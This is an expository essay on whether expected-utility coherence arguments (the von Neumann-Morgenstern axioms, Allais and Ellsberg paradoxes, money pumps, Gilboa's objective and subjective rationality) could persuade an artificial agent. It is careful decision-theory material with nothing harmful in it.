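# Whether decision-theoretic coherence arguments can persuade an artificial agent

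## What do coherence arguments claim?

Coherence arguments are arguments that an agent's preferences should, or will, satisfy the axioms of expected-utility theory, because violating those axioms is inconsistent or leaves the agent worse off. Expected-utility theory is the standard mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern axiomatized it in the 1940s, the statistician Leonard Savage extended their work in 1954, and economists and philosophers have disputed the axioms ever since. More recently, AI safety researchers have used the arguments, mostly to predict how advanced AI systems will behave.

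A coherence argument is addressed to an agent, human or artificial, whose preferences the speaker hopes to change. The agent need not share the speaker's values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* presents the normative theory as a minimal account of rationality, which covers how an agent's attitudes fit together but not which desires are appropriate. The argument is therefore the same whether the agent wants stamps or conquest. This makes coherence arguments look promising for persuading a machine whose goals nobody fully knows, but it also means the speaker can appeal to very little beyond the consistency of the agent's own attitudes.

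### Preferences, lotteries and expected utility

The theory starts from comparisons. L ≽ M means that an agent likes L at least as much as M. If L ≽ M holds and M ≽ L does not, the agent strictly prefers L, written L ≻ M. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written L ~ M.

L and M are lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes, each with a stated probability. A guaranteed outcome is a lottery with one outcome of probability 1. The mixture pL + (1 − p)M is a two-stage gamble that leads to L with probability p and to M otherwise.

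A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the expected utility of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the utility of an outcome measures how far it is preferred, or preferable, to the alternatives. Suppose an agent's utilities are 0 for a week at home, 0.6 for a week in the mountains and 1 for a week by the sea. A coin flip between the sea and home has expected utility 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore choose a guaranteed week in the mountains over the coin flip.

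### The four axioms and the theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that if an agent's preferences meet four conditions, the agent prefers whichever option has the higher weighted average of some quantity.

- Completeness: for any two lotteries L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L (or both).
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, there is some probability p for which pL + (1 − p)N ~ M.
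- Independence: for any third lottery N and any probability p above zero, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N.

Completeness is stronger than it looks, because an agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, suggests a rough test for indifference. If someone regards two options as equivalent, adding an arbitrarily small bonus to one should make them prefer it. An agent with incomplete preferences has some pair of options that it neither ranks nor judges equally good, and adding a small bonus to one of these may not make the agent prefer it.

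Transitivity rules out cyclical preferences, and few people object to it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a paper on whether maximising reward can capture every goal, treats it as nearly obvious because no coherent goal could involve such preferences. The paper explains continuity as the existence of a break-even point. If someone prefers the sea to the mountains and the mountains to home, some gamble between the sea and home must be exactly as good to them as the mountains. So no outcome can be infinitely better or worse than another. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change their ranking. This axiom made early readers sceptical of the whole result.

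The theorem, in the form that Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives for a finite set of outcomes, is that if an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms then there is a utility function u such that

L ≽ M if and only if Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω),

where the sums run over the outcomes ω, and L(ω) is the probability of ω under L. The converse holds as well: an agent that ranks lotteries by the expected value of some u satisfies all four axioms. So if an agent breaks even one of them, no utility function fits its preferences.

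The proof constructs u from the agent's own comparisons. Completeness and transitivity let us rank the outcomes from worst to best. By continuity, each outcome in between has a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. This p is the outcome's utility (0.6 for the mountains in the holiday example). Independence lets us replace each outcome in a lottery with its equivalent gamble. Every lottery then reduces to a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and its chance of the best outcome equals the original lottery's expected utility. The agent prefers whichever lottery reduces to the gamble with the larger chance of the best outcome.

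The function u is unique only up to a positive affine transformation, so au + b represents the same preferences for any a greater than zero. Multiplying the holiday utilities by 50 and adding 10 gives 10, 40 and 60. The coin flip is then worth 35, still less than the mountains' 40. Other transformations can change the preferences represented. Squaring the original utilities, for example, gives 0, 0.36 and 1, which keeps the three holidays in the same order but puts the coin flip, at 0.5, above the mountains. The zero point and unit are therefore arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, but the ratios between differences in utility reflect the agent's preferences.

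None of this is in doubt as mathematics. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) contains a machine-checked proof of the theorem, uniqueness included.

### The Allais gambles

What a violation looks like is easiest to see in an example that the French economist Maurice Allais put to Savage over lunch in Paris in May 1952, an episode that Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, describe as one of the most famous in behavioural economics. There are two choices to make. With Savage's prizes, the first is between these:

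- Gamble 1: $500,000 for certain.
- Gamble 2: $2,500,000 with probability 0.10, $500,000 with probability 0.89, nothing with probability 0.01.

And the second is between these:

- Gamble 3: $500,000 with probability 0.11, otherwise nothing.
- Gamble 4: $2,500,000 with probability 0.10, otherwise nothing.

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, because they see no point in running even a small risk of nothing when a fortune is theirs for the taking. Many of the same people prefer Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, since the chances of winning are nearly equal and the prize in Gamble 4 is five times as large. Each preference is reasonable enough on its own. To see that no utility function permits both, write x for the utility of $500,000, y for the utility of $2,500,000 and z for the utility of nothing. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 requires

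x > 0.10y + 0.89x + 0.01z, and hence 0.11x > 0.10y + 0.01z.

Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 requires

0.10y + 0.90z > 0.11x + 0.89z, and hence 0.10y + 0.01z > 0.11x.

The two results contradict each other, whatever x, y and z are.

Risk aversion of the kind a utility function can express does not explain choosing Gamble 1 together with Gamble 4. Gamble 2 is worth $695,000 on average, so someone who takes Gamble 1 gives up expected dollars, but the theory allows this. If z = 0, x = 1 and y = 1.05, so that the extra two million adds very little utility, Gamble 1 scores 1 and Gamble 2 scores 0.995. But Gamble 3 then scores 0.11 and Gamble 4 scores 0.105, so the same agent has to take Gamble 3. If y is above 1.1, the agent has to take Gambles 2 and 4 instead, and no value of y reverses only one of the two choices.

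Savage laid the gambles out as a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets, which shows where the trouble lies.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

If the draw produces a ticket from 12 to 100, Gambles 1 and 2 pay the same, and so do Gambles 3 and 4. On the other eleven tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4. Savage's sure-thing principle is that a choice between two acts should not depend on events in which both give the same result. Anyone who follows it will ignore tickets 12 to 100 and choose the same way in both situations. When the probabilities are known, the principle is equivalent to von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. The axiom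 applies here because each gamble combines an 11 per cent chance of one thing (either $500,000 outright or a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,500,000) with an 89 per cent chance of something that both gambles in the pair share.

Savage introduces the sure-thing principle with a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republicans would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrats would win, so he buys it. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, point out that the businessman is comparing two acts, while the formal postulate concerns four. They think his story better illustrates dominance, the rule against choosing an act that does worse in every state of the world. An agent could therefore find the businessman's reasoning convincing and still reject the postulate.

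### What the theorem leaves to the receiver

Someone who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 can accept every line of the algebra and correctly conclude that no utility function describes their preferences. The theorem shows only that if an agent satisfies the axioms, it ranks lotteries as an expected-utility maximiser would. It doesn't apply to an agent that rejects independence, and the proof gives that agent no reason to accept independence. Even for an agent that satisfies the axioms, the utility function u summarises preferences it already has, so it would be circular to tell the agent that it should prefer a lottery because that lottery has the higher expected utility.

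Any persuasive force has to come from the case for the axioms, and Savage acknowledged the limits of that case. He wrote that one can call von Neumann and Morgenstern's postulates arbitrary "without the slightest fear of rigorous refutation". He thought a more appealing set of postulates or a good example might move the critic, and he reported that one serious critic had come round on learning that parts of the system follow from the sure-thing principle. He also imagined a person who seldom makes mistakes in logic but flouts the postulates because they conflict with his taste, and did not see how he could really controvert such a person. He could only reply that discovering a cycle in his own preferences made him uncomfortable, much as finding a contradiction in his beliefs did, which is a good reply to somebody who feels the same way.

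In *Representation theorems and the foundations of decision theory*, Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue that representation theorems cannot justify the rule that people should maximise expected utility, although many writers treat these theorems as its foundation.

Even a receiver who accepts the sure-thing principle learns from the Allais gambles only that it must give up either one of its preferences or the principle. It could switch to Gamble 2, or to Gamble 3, as Savage did, calling his first answer an error. It could also keep both preferences after careful thought and drop the principle. Savage allowed for this possibility, and held that anyone who still had both preferences after such thought must abandon or modify the principle.

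### Representation theorems, Dutch books and money pumps

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is a representation theorem, a proof that preferences satisfying certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. It takes probabilities as given, so it suits cases where they are known, such as roulette, better than cases where they are not, such as elections. Savage's theorem does not assume probabilities. He begins with states of the world, consequences, and acts, which are functions that assign a consequence to each state. From seven postulates about preferences among acts, he derives a unique probability measure over the states and a utility function over the consequences. A person who satisfies the postulates chooses as if maximising expected utility under that measure and utility function, though Pawitan and Lee note that the person need not be aware of having either.

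Someone who makes the Allais choices violates an axiom, but neither theorem shows that they lose anything by doing so. Two other kinds of argument are meant to show such a loss.

Dutch book arguments concern beliefs. In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti separately treated a person's probability for an event as the price at which they would take either side of a bet on it. Suppose someone's fair price is $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if horse A wins, $30 for a similar ticket on horse B, and $70 for a ticket that pays $100 if either wins. A bookmaker buys the two single tickets from this person for $60 and sells them the joint ticket for $70. This person is $10 down before the race, and the payouts cancel whichever horse wins. Ramsey and de Finetti proved that a bettor is safe from such guaranteed losses if and only if their prices obey the axioms of probability.

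According to Pawitan and Lee, the argument assumes that the agent has a precise price for every event, is equally willing to buy or sell at that price, and bets at stakes small enough that each dollar matters as much as the last. Its conclusion is about degrees of belief, not preferences among outcomes, so an agent with coherent probabilities could still violate the independence axiom.

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that leaves it worse off by its own preferences. In the standard example, an agent with cyclic preferences pays a little for each trade around the cycle. Money pump arguments conclude that an agent that violates a given axiom is open to a dominated strategy, meaning a course of action that does worse, by the agent's own preferences, than another that was available. This conclusion at least appeals to something the receiver cares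 about. But preferences alone don't determine which trades an agent will make, so the argument also needs assumptions about whether the agent accepts every trade it does not mind, whether it foresees later offers, and whether it takes account of options it has already turned down. The receiver can object to any of these assumptions.

### The dispute over "coherence theorems"

Writers on AI safety have often failed to distinguish these arguments. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected to this in a 2023 essay, *There are no coherence theorems*. He defines a coherence theorem as one stating that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. He argues that none of the results people cite meets this definition. The von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage theorems do not refer to dominated strategies, and Dutch books constrain only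 beliefs.

The complete class theorem, which grew out of Abraham Wald's work in statistics, is probably the nearest candidate for a coherence theorem. Roughly, if no alternative to a policy does at least as well in every possible world and better in some, then that policy maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the worlds. This connects dominance with expected utility, but the theorem assumes that the agent has a utility for the result of each action in each world, which an agent with incomplete preferences does not have.

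Critics replied that the title of Thornley's essay was wrong. They argued that the theorems exist and bear on agents that act coherently in some sense, and that one can dispute whether their assumptions hold without denying that they are theorems. One commenter compared the essay to saying there are no impossibility theorems about voting, on the grounds that the assumptions of Kenneth Arrow's theorem are not universally proven. Others preferred a looser definition, under which a coherence theorem shows that an agent that avoids a particular kind of self-defeat has a particular kind of consistency.

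Thornley answered with eight quotations from online discussions to show that his definition matched common usage. According to one of them, the theorems show that any system either acts like an expected-utility maximiser or throws away resources. He added that it did not matter much what the theorems were called, because none of them shows that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must maximise expected utility.

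The critics have a fair complaint about vocabulary, and usage has not shifted toward Thornley's. Levine still introduced von Neumann and Morgenstern's result as "the classical coherence theorem" in September 2026. But Thornley is right on the substance. Nobody in the exchange produced a theorem that establishes the full conclusion on its own. The most direct attempt combined the complete class theorem with money pumps against cyclic and incomplete preferences, and a money pump needs assumptions of its own. This matters more than the name to an agent receiving the argument, because it can contest only the premises of a proof, but with a money pump it can also contest the account of how it would trade.

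### Describing, advising and predicting

People use the axioms for three different jobs, and an argument that is good for one of them can be useless for another.

Coherence arguments can be read as describing how an agent behaves. Savage accepted that his postulates could serve as an empirical theory of how people decide, though a crude and shallow one. Similarly, researchers in inverse reinforcement learning use a machine's behaviour to infer the utility function it is effectively maximising. The quality of such a description depends on how well it fits the agent's behaviour, not on whether the agent accepts it.

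The axioms can also serve as advice. Savage mainly used them "to police my own decisions for consistency". He compared them to logic, which few people value as a theory of how humans actually think. Read this way, each axiom is a rationality requirement, a condition on how an agent's attitudes must fit together for the agent to count as rational. This use requires an agent to receive the advice. According to Dietrich and colleagues, decision theorists speak of "preaching" the axioms, but the agent who hears them may not be persuaded.

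Coherence arguments are also used to predict how advanced AI will behave. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reconstructs the argument that, because of the coherence arguments, advanced AI will tend to be goal-directed, consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. She defends a connection of this kind against the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who had denied it. Such a prediction needs a mechanism, but the agent need not agree with the arguments for the mechanism to work. Levine proposes selection. An agent with intransitive preferences will pay to trade its way around a cycle and end up poorer, so competition may over time favour agents that look like maximisers, even if nobody designed them that way.

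An exchange in the comments on *There are no coherence theorems* shows how easily the second and third uses can be confused. Thornley had argued that an agent with incomplete preferences could escape the money pump by never choosing an option worse than one it had previously turned down. Johan Gustafsson, a philosopher who has written a book defending money-pump arguments for the axioms, objected that the agent has no reason to take the earlier option into account once it is gone. Thornley was willing to grant this, because he was disputing the claim that sufficiently advanced artificial agents *will* satisfy the axioms, and an agent can be disposed to behave in a certain way whether or not it has a reason to. Gustafsson saw no reason to think that considering only the options still ahead would be less plausible for artificial agents than for any others.

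If Thornley is right about the gap between dispositions and reasons, a machine might satisfy every axiom because of training or competition, without ever having considered an argument. Another machine might be given an excellent argument that settles what rationality requires and still choose exactly as before. Predicting that an AI system will become coherent because someone persuades it therefore requires both a sound argument for the axioms and a system whose choices such an argument can affect.

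## What must an agent be like for an argument to persuade it?

A valid argument does not by itself move anyone to its conclusion. The classic demonstration is Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), a three-page dialogue in the philosophy journal *Mind*. The Tortoise asks Achilles to write down two premises and a conclusion from Euclid:

- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
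- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

Achilles thinks that anyone who accepts premises A and B must accept conclusion Z. The Tortoise asks him to imagine a reader who accepts A and B but does not accept that if A and B are true, Z must be true. Achilles concedes that logic does not yet require this reader to accept Z. The Tortoise then plays the part of that reader and challenges Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept Z.

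Achilles asks the Tortoise to grant the hypothetical, C, and the Tortoise does so at once. But someone might accept A, B and C and still fail to see that Z follows, so Achilles needs a further hypothetical, D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants D too but still doubts Z. Achilles protests that logic now forces him to accept Z, and the Tortoise has him write that down as E. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles has recorded a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

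Achilles is wrong to agree that the argument needs C, because A and B already entail Z. The problem is that the Tortoise never infers what follows from the premises he accepts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), he refuses to apply modus ponens, the rule that leads from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". Accepting modus ponens as another premise doesn't help him, because he would have to apply the rule to that premise too.

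A coherence argument can fail in the same way. Suppose a receiver accepts both that its preferences should satisfy the independence axiom and that preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 violates it. If the receiver does not draw conclusions from what it accepts, neither a clearer statement of the axiom nor a machine-checked proof of the theorem will help.

### Means and ends

A coherence argument is also supposed to change what the agent chooses, so drawing the right conclusion isn't enough. The philosopher James Dreier worked out a practical version of Carroll's dialogue, using a means/ends rule. The rule, which Jollimore (2005) quotes in *Why Is Instrumental Rationality Rational*, is roughly that if you desire something and believe a certain action will get it, you ought to take that action.

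The philosopher John Broome gives an example of a man who ignores the rule. The man knows that his hotel is on fire and that the only way out is through the window. He intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill singing until the flames reach him. He has no false belief to correct. Suppose we gave him another desire, to take the means to his ends. Going through the window would then serve two of his desires, but he would still sit there, because the thought that an action would serve one of his desires does not move him. Means-end reasoning cannot be just one more desire, because without it no desire leads to action. Jollimore points out that the agent need not acknowledge the rule, only be motivated to act as it requires, so a machine could follow the rule without containing any statement of it.

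Dreier concluded from this that "the only ultimate sort of reasons are instrumental reasons". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that even if nobody can respond to reasons without this disposition, nothing follows about which reasons there are. The Tortoise may have a reason to believe Z simply because the evidence supports it, whether or not he responds to the evidence. Finlay, in *Against All Reason*, denies that any norm of reason requires agents to take the means to their ends. Agents would have to be able to violate such a norm, and it would also have to meet a condition of reasonable expectation, but he finds no version that satisfies both requirements. He instead derives the requirement to pursue a means from each particular desire for an end.

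Persuasion doesn't depend on how this dispute turns out. Whatever reasons a receiver has, telling it that its preferences lead to a loss will change nothing unless it is disposed to avoid such losses. The dispute does affect how we describe a failure. Some philosophers hold that nobody can will an end without willing the means. If so, the man on the windowsill does not really intend to live. Likewise, an agent that says it wants money but gives it up without resistance may not want money at all, in which case a money pump would take nothing it cares about.

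Peter Railton used the same regress to answer a sceptic who asks why anyone should comply with the norms of practical rationality. Railton thinks that by asking whether compliance would advance their ends, the sceptic already shows a commitment to instrumental rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that the sceptic may be capable of means-end reasoning and still ask why they should use it. That seems right as philosophy, but an agent that asks what it would gain by being coherent at least shows the kind of concern that a money-pump argument depends on.

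### Could an argument persuade every mind?

If being persuaded takes certain dispositions, it should be possible to build a mind without them. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, claims that for every argument, however convincing it seems to us, at least one possible mind does not accept it. He first argues that a claim about all minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less has two to the trillionth chances to be false. This is only suggestive, since some claims are true of every such mind, such as the claim that a trillion bits are enough to specify it.

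Yudkowsky's other argument is better, because it describes how to build a mind that a given argument doesn't persuade. He imagines a mind in which a certain transistor outputs +3 volts when the mind assents to an argument. A second mind is nearly identical, except that at the critical moment a little gray man climbs out of a trapdoor under the transistor and sets the output to −3 volts, however good the argument is. This second mind breaks no physical law. Yudkowsky concludes that "compulsion is not a property of arguments; it is a property of minds".

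He argues against the idea that an AI contains a core of reasonableness, separate from its code, that would recognise a good enough argument and override the code. Programmers could build an AI that reviews its own code and hands it back to them, but it would review the code the way they had designed it to. This counts against expecting a machine to adopt the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms just because it is intelligent enough to understand them.

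A later essay, *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, extends the claim to logic and evidence. Some possible minds reject modus ponens. Others expect whatever has happened often to stop happening, and they treat this method's past failures as a reason to trust it. Another kind of mind never learns. Suppose it believes that a monkey filled an urn with ten balls, choosing each one independently with a one-in-four chance of red. After drawing three red balls, this mind still gives the next ball a one-in-four chance of being red. By its own assumptions it is correct, because no ball carries information about any other. A mind that started with such beliefs about everything would never learn from experience, but it would obey the probability axioms, so no one could make a Dutch book against it.

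Every argument fails to persuade some possible mind, so this failure is not a defect specific to coherence arguments. The essay does not conclude from this that arithmetic or the age of the Earth is a matter of opinion.

Some readers replied that most of these strange minds would not last. For example, a mind that does not want to die and believes a certain poison will kill it, but concludes that it should drink the poison, will soon die. So perhaps we should consider only minds that can function in a moderately complex environment, roughly, minds that get what they want more often than they would if they did not want it. Such minds may share some inferences, and modus ponens is a good candidate.

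Commenters on the later essay argued about whether this restriction is circular. One distinguished an argument that could convince even a rock from one that could convince any sufficiently sane and intelligent mind. Another objected that "sane" just means using modus ponens and expecting the future to resemble the past. A third defined sanity as a strong tendency to draw true conclusions from many different bodies of evidence. This definition avoids the circularity because it requires success without specifying the methods. But it allows a mind that generally succeeds to be immovable on one question, and some people benefit from ignoring arguments that threaten their job or popularity.

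We can see whether functioning minds must accept the independence axiom, as they must accept modus ponens, by looking at how people who violate it fare. Someone who takes Gamble 1 and then Gamble 4 violates the axiom and wins $750,000 on average over the two choices. After correcting himself, Savage preferred Gambles 1 and 3, which satisfy the axiom and are worth $555,000 on average. Gambles 2 and 4 also satisfy it and are worth $945,000. So the violator wins more on average than one person who obeys the axiom and less than another. Dollars are not utility, but the violator has no complaint by their own standards either, because they got the gamble they preferred in each choice.

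Many people make choices that violate the independence axiom and live ordinary lives. The appeal to functioning minds may therefore establish modus ponens and some form of means-end reasoning, but not independence. An argument for independence would have to show that agents who violate it lose something over a series of choices, and what they lose depends on how they plan.

### What a receiver needs

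In a simple money pump, an agent prefers a week by the sea to a week in the mountains, the mountains to home, and home to the sea. It holds a voucher for the sea and will pay a dollar for any swap to something it prefers. It swaps the sea for home, home for the mountains, and the mountains for the sea, ending up with its original voucher and $3 less. Suppose somebody explains this to the agent before it trades, hoping it will drop one of the preferences or at least refuse one of the swaps. For the explanation to have that effect, the agent needs five things.

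1. Preferences that its choices can thwart. If the agent does not mind being $3 poorer, the swaps cost it nothing.
2. A representation of those preferences. The premises of the argument are claims about what the agent prefers, and it has to be able to recognise that they are true of itself.
3. Rules of inference that it actually applies. These take it from its three preferences to the forecast that it will pay $3 for nothing.
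4. A disposition to treat the loss as a reason. Otherwise the agent will make the forecast correctly and then make the swaps.
5. Some way to revise its preferences or its choices. Whether reasoning alone can do this is a separate problem, which Broome's account of reasoning addresses.

An agent could lack the last four items on the list and still be fully coherent, since the axioms only concern how its preferences fit together. The list describes what an agent needs for an argument to make it coherent.

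A device can seek a goal without having any of the features that would let an argument persuade it. Suppose an installer has set a thermostat badly, so that the heating comes on below 20 degrees and the cooling comes on above 18. At 19 degrees both run, and the house wastes power all day. We could say that the thermostat "wants" the room to be warmer and cooler at once, but it has no preference against wasting power. It also has no representation of its settings, makes no inferences, and cannot change the settings itself. The argument against these settings is excellent, but it cannot persuade the thermostat, so it should be given to the owner.

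A coherence argument gives an expected-utility maximiser no reason to change its choices, even if it meets every other condition on the list. By the converse of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, it already satisfies all four axioms, so it can agree with every step of the argument and choose exactly as it did before. It may still be unreasonable in other ways. *Rationality of Belief* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2004) describes a graduate student who is certain that he is among the best economists in the world. When he fails his exams, he updates his beliefs by Bayes's rule. Because he gave zero probability to being less than brilliant, he concludes that his professors are not clever enough to recognise his ideas. His beliefs need correcting, but a coherence argument is the wrong way to do it, since he may satisfy all of Savage's axioms.

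Agents with cyclic preferences are the most obvious candidates for persuasion, but even with them the argument can fail at several points. Suppose a trading program looks up each offered swap in a table and accepts if the table ranks the new item higher. If nothing in the program treats money as worth having, it lacks even the first item on the list. Suppose its designers then add a goal of keeping as much money as possible and a language module that can read the table and correctly predict the $3 loss, but the table alone still decides the trades. The program can now explain the money pump, but it will still lose money to it every time. If the designers let the forecast block a trade, the program will refuse the last swap. The argument will then have changed the program's choices but not its preferences, which are still cyclic in the table. The argument can change those preferences only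 if the program can also edit the table, and even then it doesn't determine which of the three entries to edit.

### Gilboa's test

Instead of asking which capacities allow an argument to work, one can ask whether the argument does work and define rationality by the answer. Gilboa (2014), in *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm*, does this. Behaviour is irrational for an agent if the agent feels uneasy or embarrassed when someone shows it an analysis of its choices. A decision is rational for an agent if analysis does not make the agent regret it. (The word "embarrassed" was a suggestion of the psychologist Amos Tversky.)

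Gilboa does not allow the analysis to introduce new facts, because an agent can regret a reasonable decision once it learns how things turned out. The agent must also have been able to carry out the analysis when it made the decision, because people are not usually embarrassed to have missed something that required an enormous computation or unusual imagination.

Gilboa illustrates these limits with framing effects and chess. A framing effect occurs when people choose differently because the same options are described in different words. Gilboa has seen many students do this in class, and none of them tried to defend it. He conjectures that framing effects are irrational for most people and that teaching can reduce them. In chess, if the rules make the game finite, then by a theorem Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913, either White can force a win, or Black can, or both can force at least a draw.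 Logic alone determines which of these is true and how to play perfectly, but nobody has a practicable way to work it out. Someone who learns Zermelo's theorem will therefore play no better than before, and, unlike the students, has no reason to be ashamed.

The definition is meant to help decision theorists choose between teaching people an axiom they violate and changing the theory to fit them. If most violators are embarrassed, teaching may help them make decisions that they themselves consider better. If most are unperturbed, Gilboa sees little hope for the axiom as a norm. Whether an axiom is a requirement of rationality therefore depends on how people respond, which experimenters have tried to find out and theorems cannot establish. The answer can vary with education, culture and the stakes. The person Savage imagined, who flouts the postulates as a matter of taste, is rational on this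 definition.

Gilboa says in a footnote that the decision maker could be an organisation or a computer program, provided that we can converse with it and it can express embarrassment. He also worries that embarrassment is hard to measure and that people might manipulate its expression. The worry is more serious for a program that produces fluent text. Such a program may write that it regrets a choice and then make the same choice again, so a change in what it chooses is better evidence than a statement of regret.

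### Being right and not being wrong

Gilboa calls a decision objectively rational if an agent can be convinced that it is right, whatever the agent was inclined to do beforehand, and subjectively rational if the agent cannot be convinced that it is wrong. For someone who wants only to live as long as possible, not smoking is objectively rational, because the evidence would convince any reasonable person. As Gilboa saw it in 2014, the evidence on mobile phones would convince nobody either way, so using a phone and avoiding one were both subjectively rational, but neither was objectively rational.

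Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) formalized this distinction in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*. Their agent chooses among acts, which assign a lottery to each state of the world, and it has two preference relations. The first, f ≽ₒ g, means that the agent can convince others that f is at least as good as g. The second, f ≽ₛ g, means that the agent ranks f at least as high as g when it has to choose, and nobody can convince it that this is wrong.

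Both relations are transitive, but for different reasons. For ≽ₒ, transitivity is a rule for building proofs. Joining a proof that f is at least as good as g with a proof that g is at least as good as h gives a proof that f is at least as good as h. For ≽ₛ, transitivity is a check on preferences the agent already has, since the agent would be embarrassed to notice a cycle in its choices. Both relations also satisfy continuity and monotonicity. Monotonicity requires the agent to rank f at least as high as g if f is at least as good as g in every state.

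The relations differ on completeness and independence. ≽ₛ must be complete, because the agent always makes a decision in the end. ≽ₒ may leave two acts unranked unless both are constant, meaning that each gives the same lottery whatever the state. But ≽ₒ must satisfy independence in full, whereas ≽ₛ need only satisfy it when the third act, which is mixed with each of the two being compared, is constant.

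Two further axioms link the relations.

- Consistency: if f ≽ₒ g, then f ≽ₛ g. An agent that can be convinced that f is at least as good as g should choose accordingly.
- Caution: if f is a constant act and g ≽ₒ f does not hold, then f ≽ₛ g. Unless there is a proof that the uncertain act is at least as good, the agent does not prefer it to the constant one.

Gilboa and colleagues proved that a pair of relations satisfies all these axioms if and only if a single utility function u and a single set C of probability distributions, called priors, represent both of them:

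f ≽ₒ g if and only if E_p[u(f)] ≥ E_p[u(g)] for every prior p in C,

f ≽ₛ g if and only if the minimum of E_p[u(f)] over C ≥ the minimum of E_p[u(g)] over C.

Here E_p[u(f)] is the expected utility of f when the prior p gives the probabilities of the states. An agent can convince others that f is at least as good as g when f's expected utility is at least as high as g's under every prior in the set. When it has to choose, it compares the acts by their lowest expected utility across those priors.

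### Betting on the urn

The standard example for such a model is an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. It contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. An agent can bet on one colour or two, and wins $100 if it draws a ball of a colour it bet on. Let $100 have utility 1 and $0 have utility 0, and let b be the probability of drawing black, which could be anything from 0 to 2/3. The set C contains one prior for each possible value of b.

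| Bet | Expected utility | Under the worst prior |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | b | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1 − b | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

A bet on black or yellow does at least as well as a bet on black alone for every value of b, so the agent can convince anybody that it is at least as good. But a bet on red does better than a bet on black if b is below 1/3, and worse if b is above 1/3. The same is true of a bet on red or yellow compared with one on black or yellow. So ≽ₒ ranks neither pair.

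But the agent must bet on something, and under the worst-prior rule it prefers red to black (1/3 against 0) and black or yellow to red or yellow (2/3 against 1/3). Many people have these preferences. No single probability fits them, because preferring red requires b to be less than 1/3 and preferring black or yellow requires it to be more. They also violate the sure-thing principle. If the ball is yellow, both bets in the first pair lose and both in the second pair win, so the principle requires the agent to ignore yellow when comparing the bets in each pair. An agent that prefers red to black would then have to prefer red or yellow to black or yellow.

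Gilboa and colleagues think that pointing this out need not embarrass the agent, because mixing two acts can remove uncertainty. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent gets a bet on black or a bet on yellow. Its chance of winning is 1/3 whatever the urn contains. If the coin decides between red and yellow, the chance is (1 − b)/2, which could be as low as 1/6. So although the agent prefers red to black, it prefers the mixture of black and yellow to the mixture of red and yellow. Independence forbids this reversal, but the agent can explain it. Exactly 60 balls are black or yellow, so each bet offsets the uncertainty in the other. Mixing with a constant act doesn't offset any uncertainty, so the agent still prefers red when the coin decides between a bet and a guaranteed $100. The worst-case values are then 2/3 for red and 1/2 for black.

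The agent preferred red to black as a way of deciding after the evidence had run out, not because of a proof. Independence is persuasive for preferences that do rest on proofs, because it extends the proof by one step. It then works like modus ponens in Carroll's dialogue, as a rule that an agent either uses or does not. If an agent does not use the rule, telling it about the axiom gives it another premise without making it apply the rule.

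Caution is the weakest part of the model, and the paper acknowledges that it is demanding. An agent choosing between the bet on black and a lottery that pays $100 with probability 0.01, whatever colour it draws, must take the lottery, because there might be no black balls and so nobody can prove that the bet is at least as good. It must do this even though as many as 60 of the 90 balls might be black. Without Caution, ≽ₛ can have a smaller set of priors inside C. An agent that considers only urns with between 20 and 40 black balls would still make Ellsberg's choices, but it would turn down the lottery. If ≽ₛ also satisfies independence in full, the smaller set contains a single prior and the agent maximises expected utility. If it estimated that there were 30 black balls, for instance, it would be indifferent between the two bets in each of Ellsberg's pairs.

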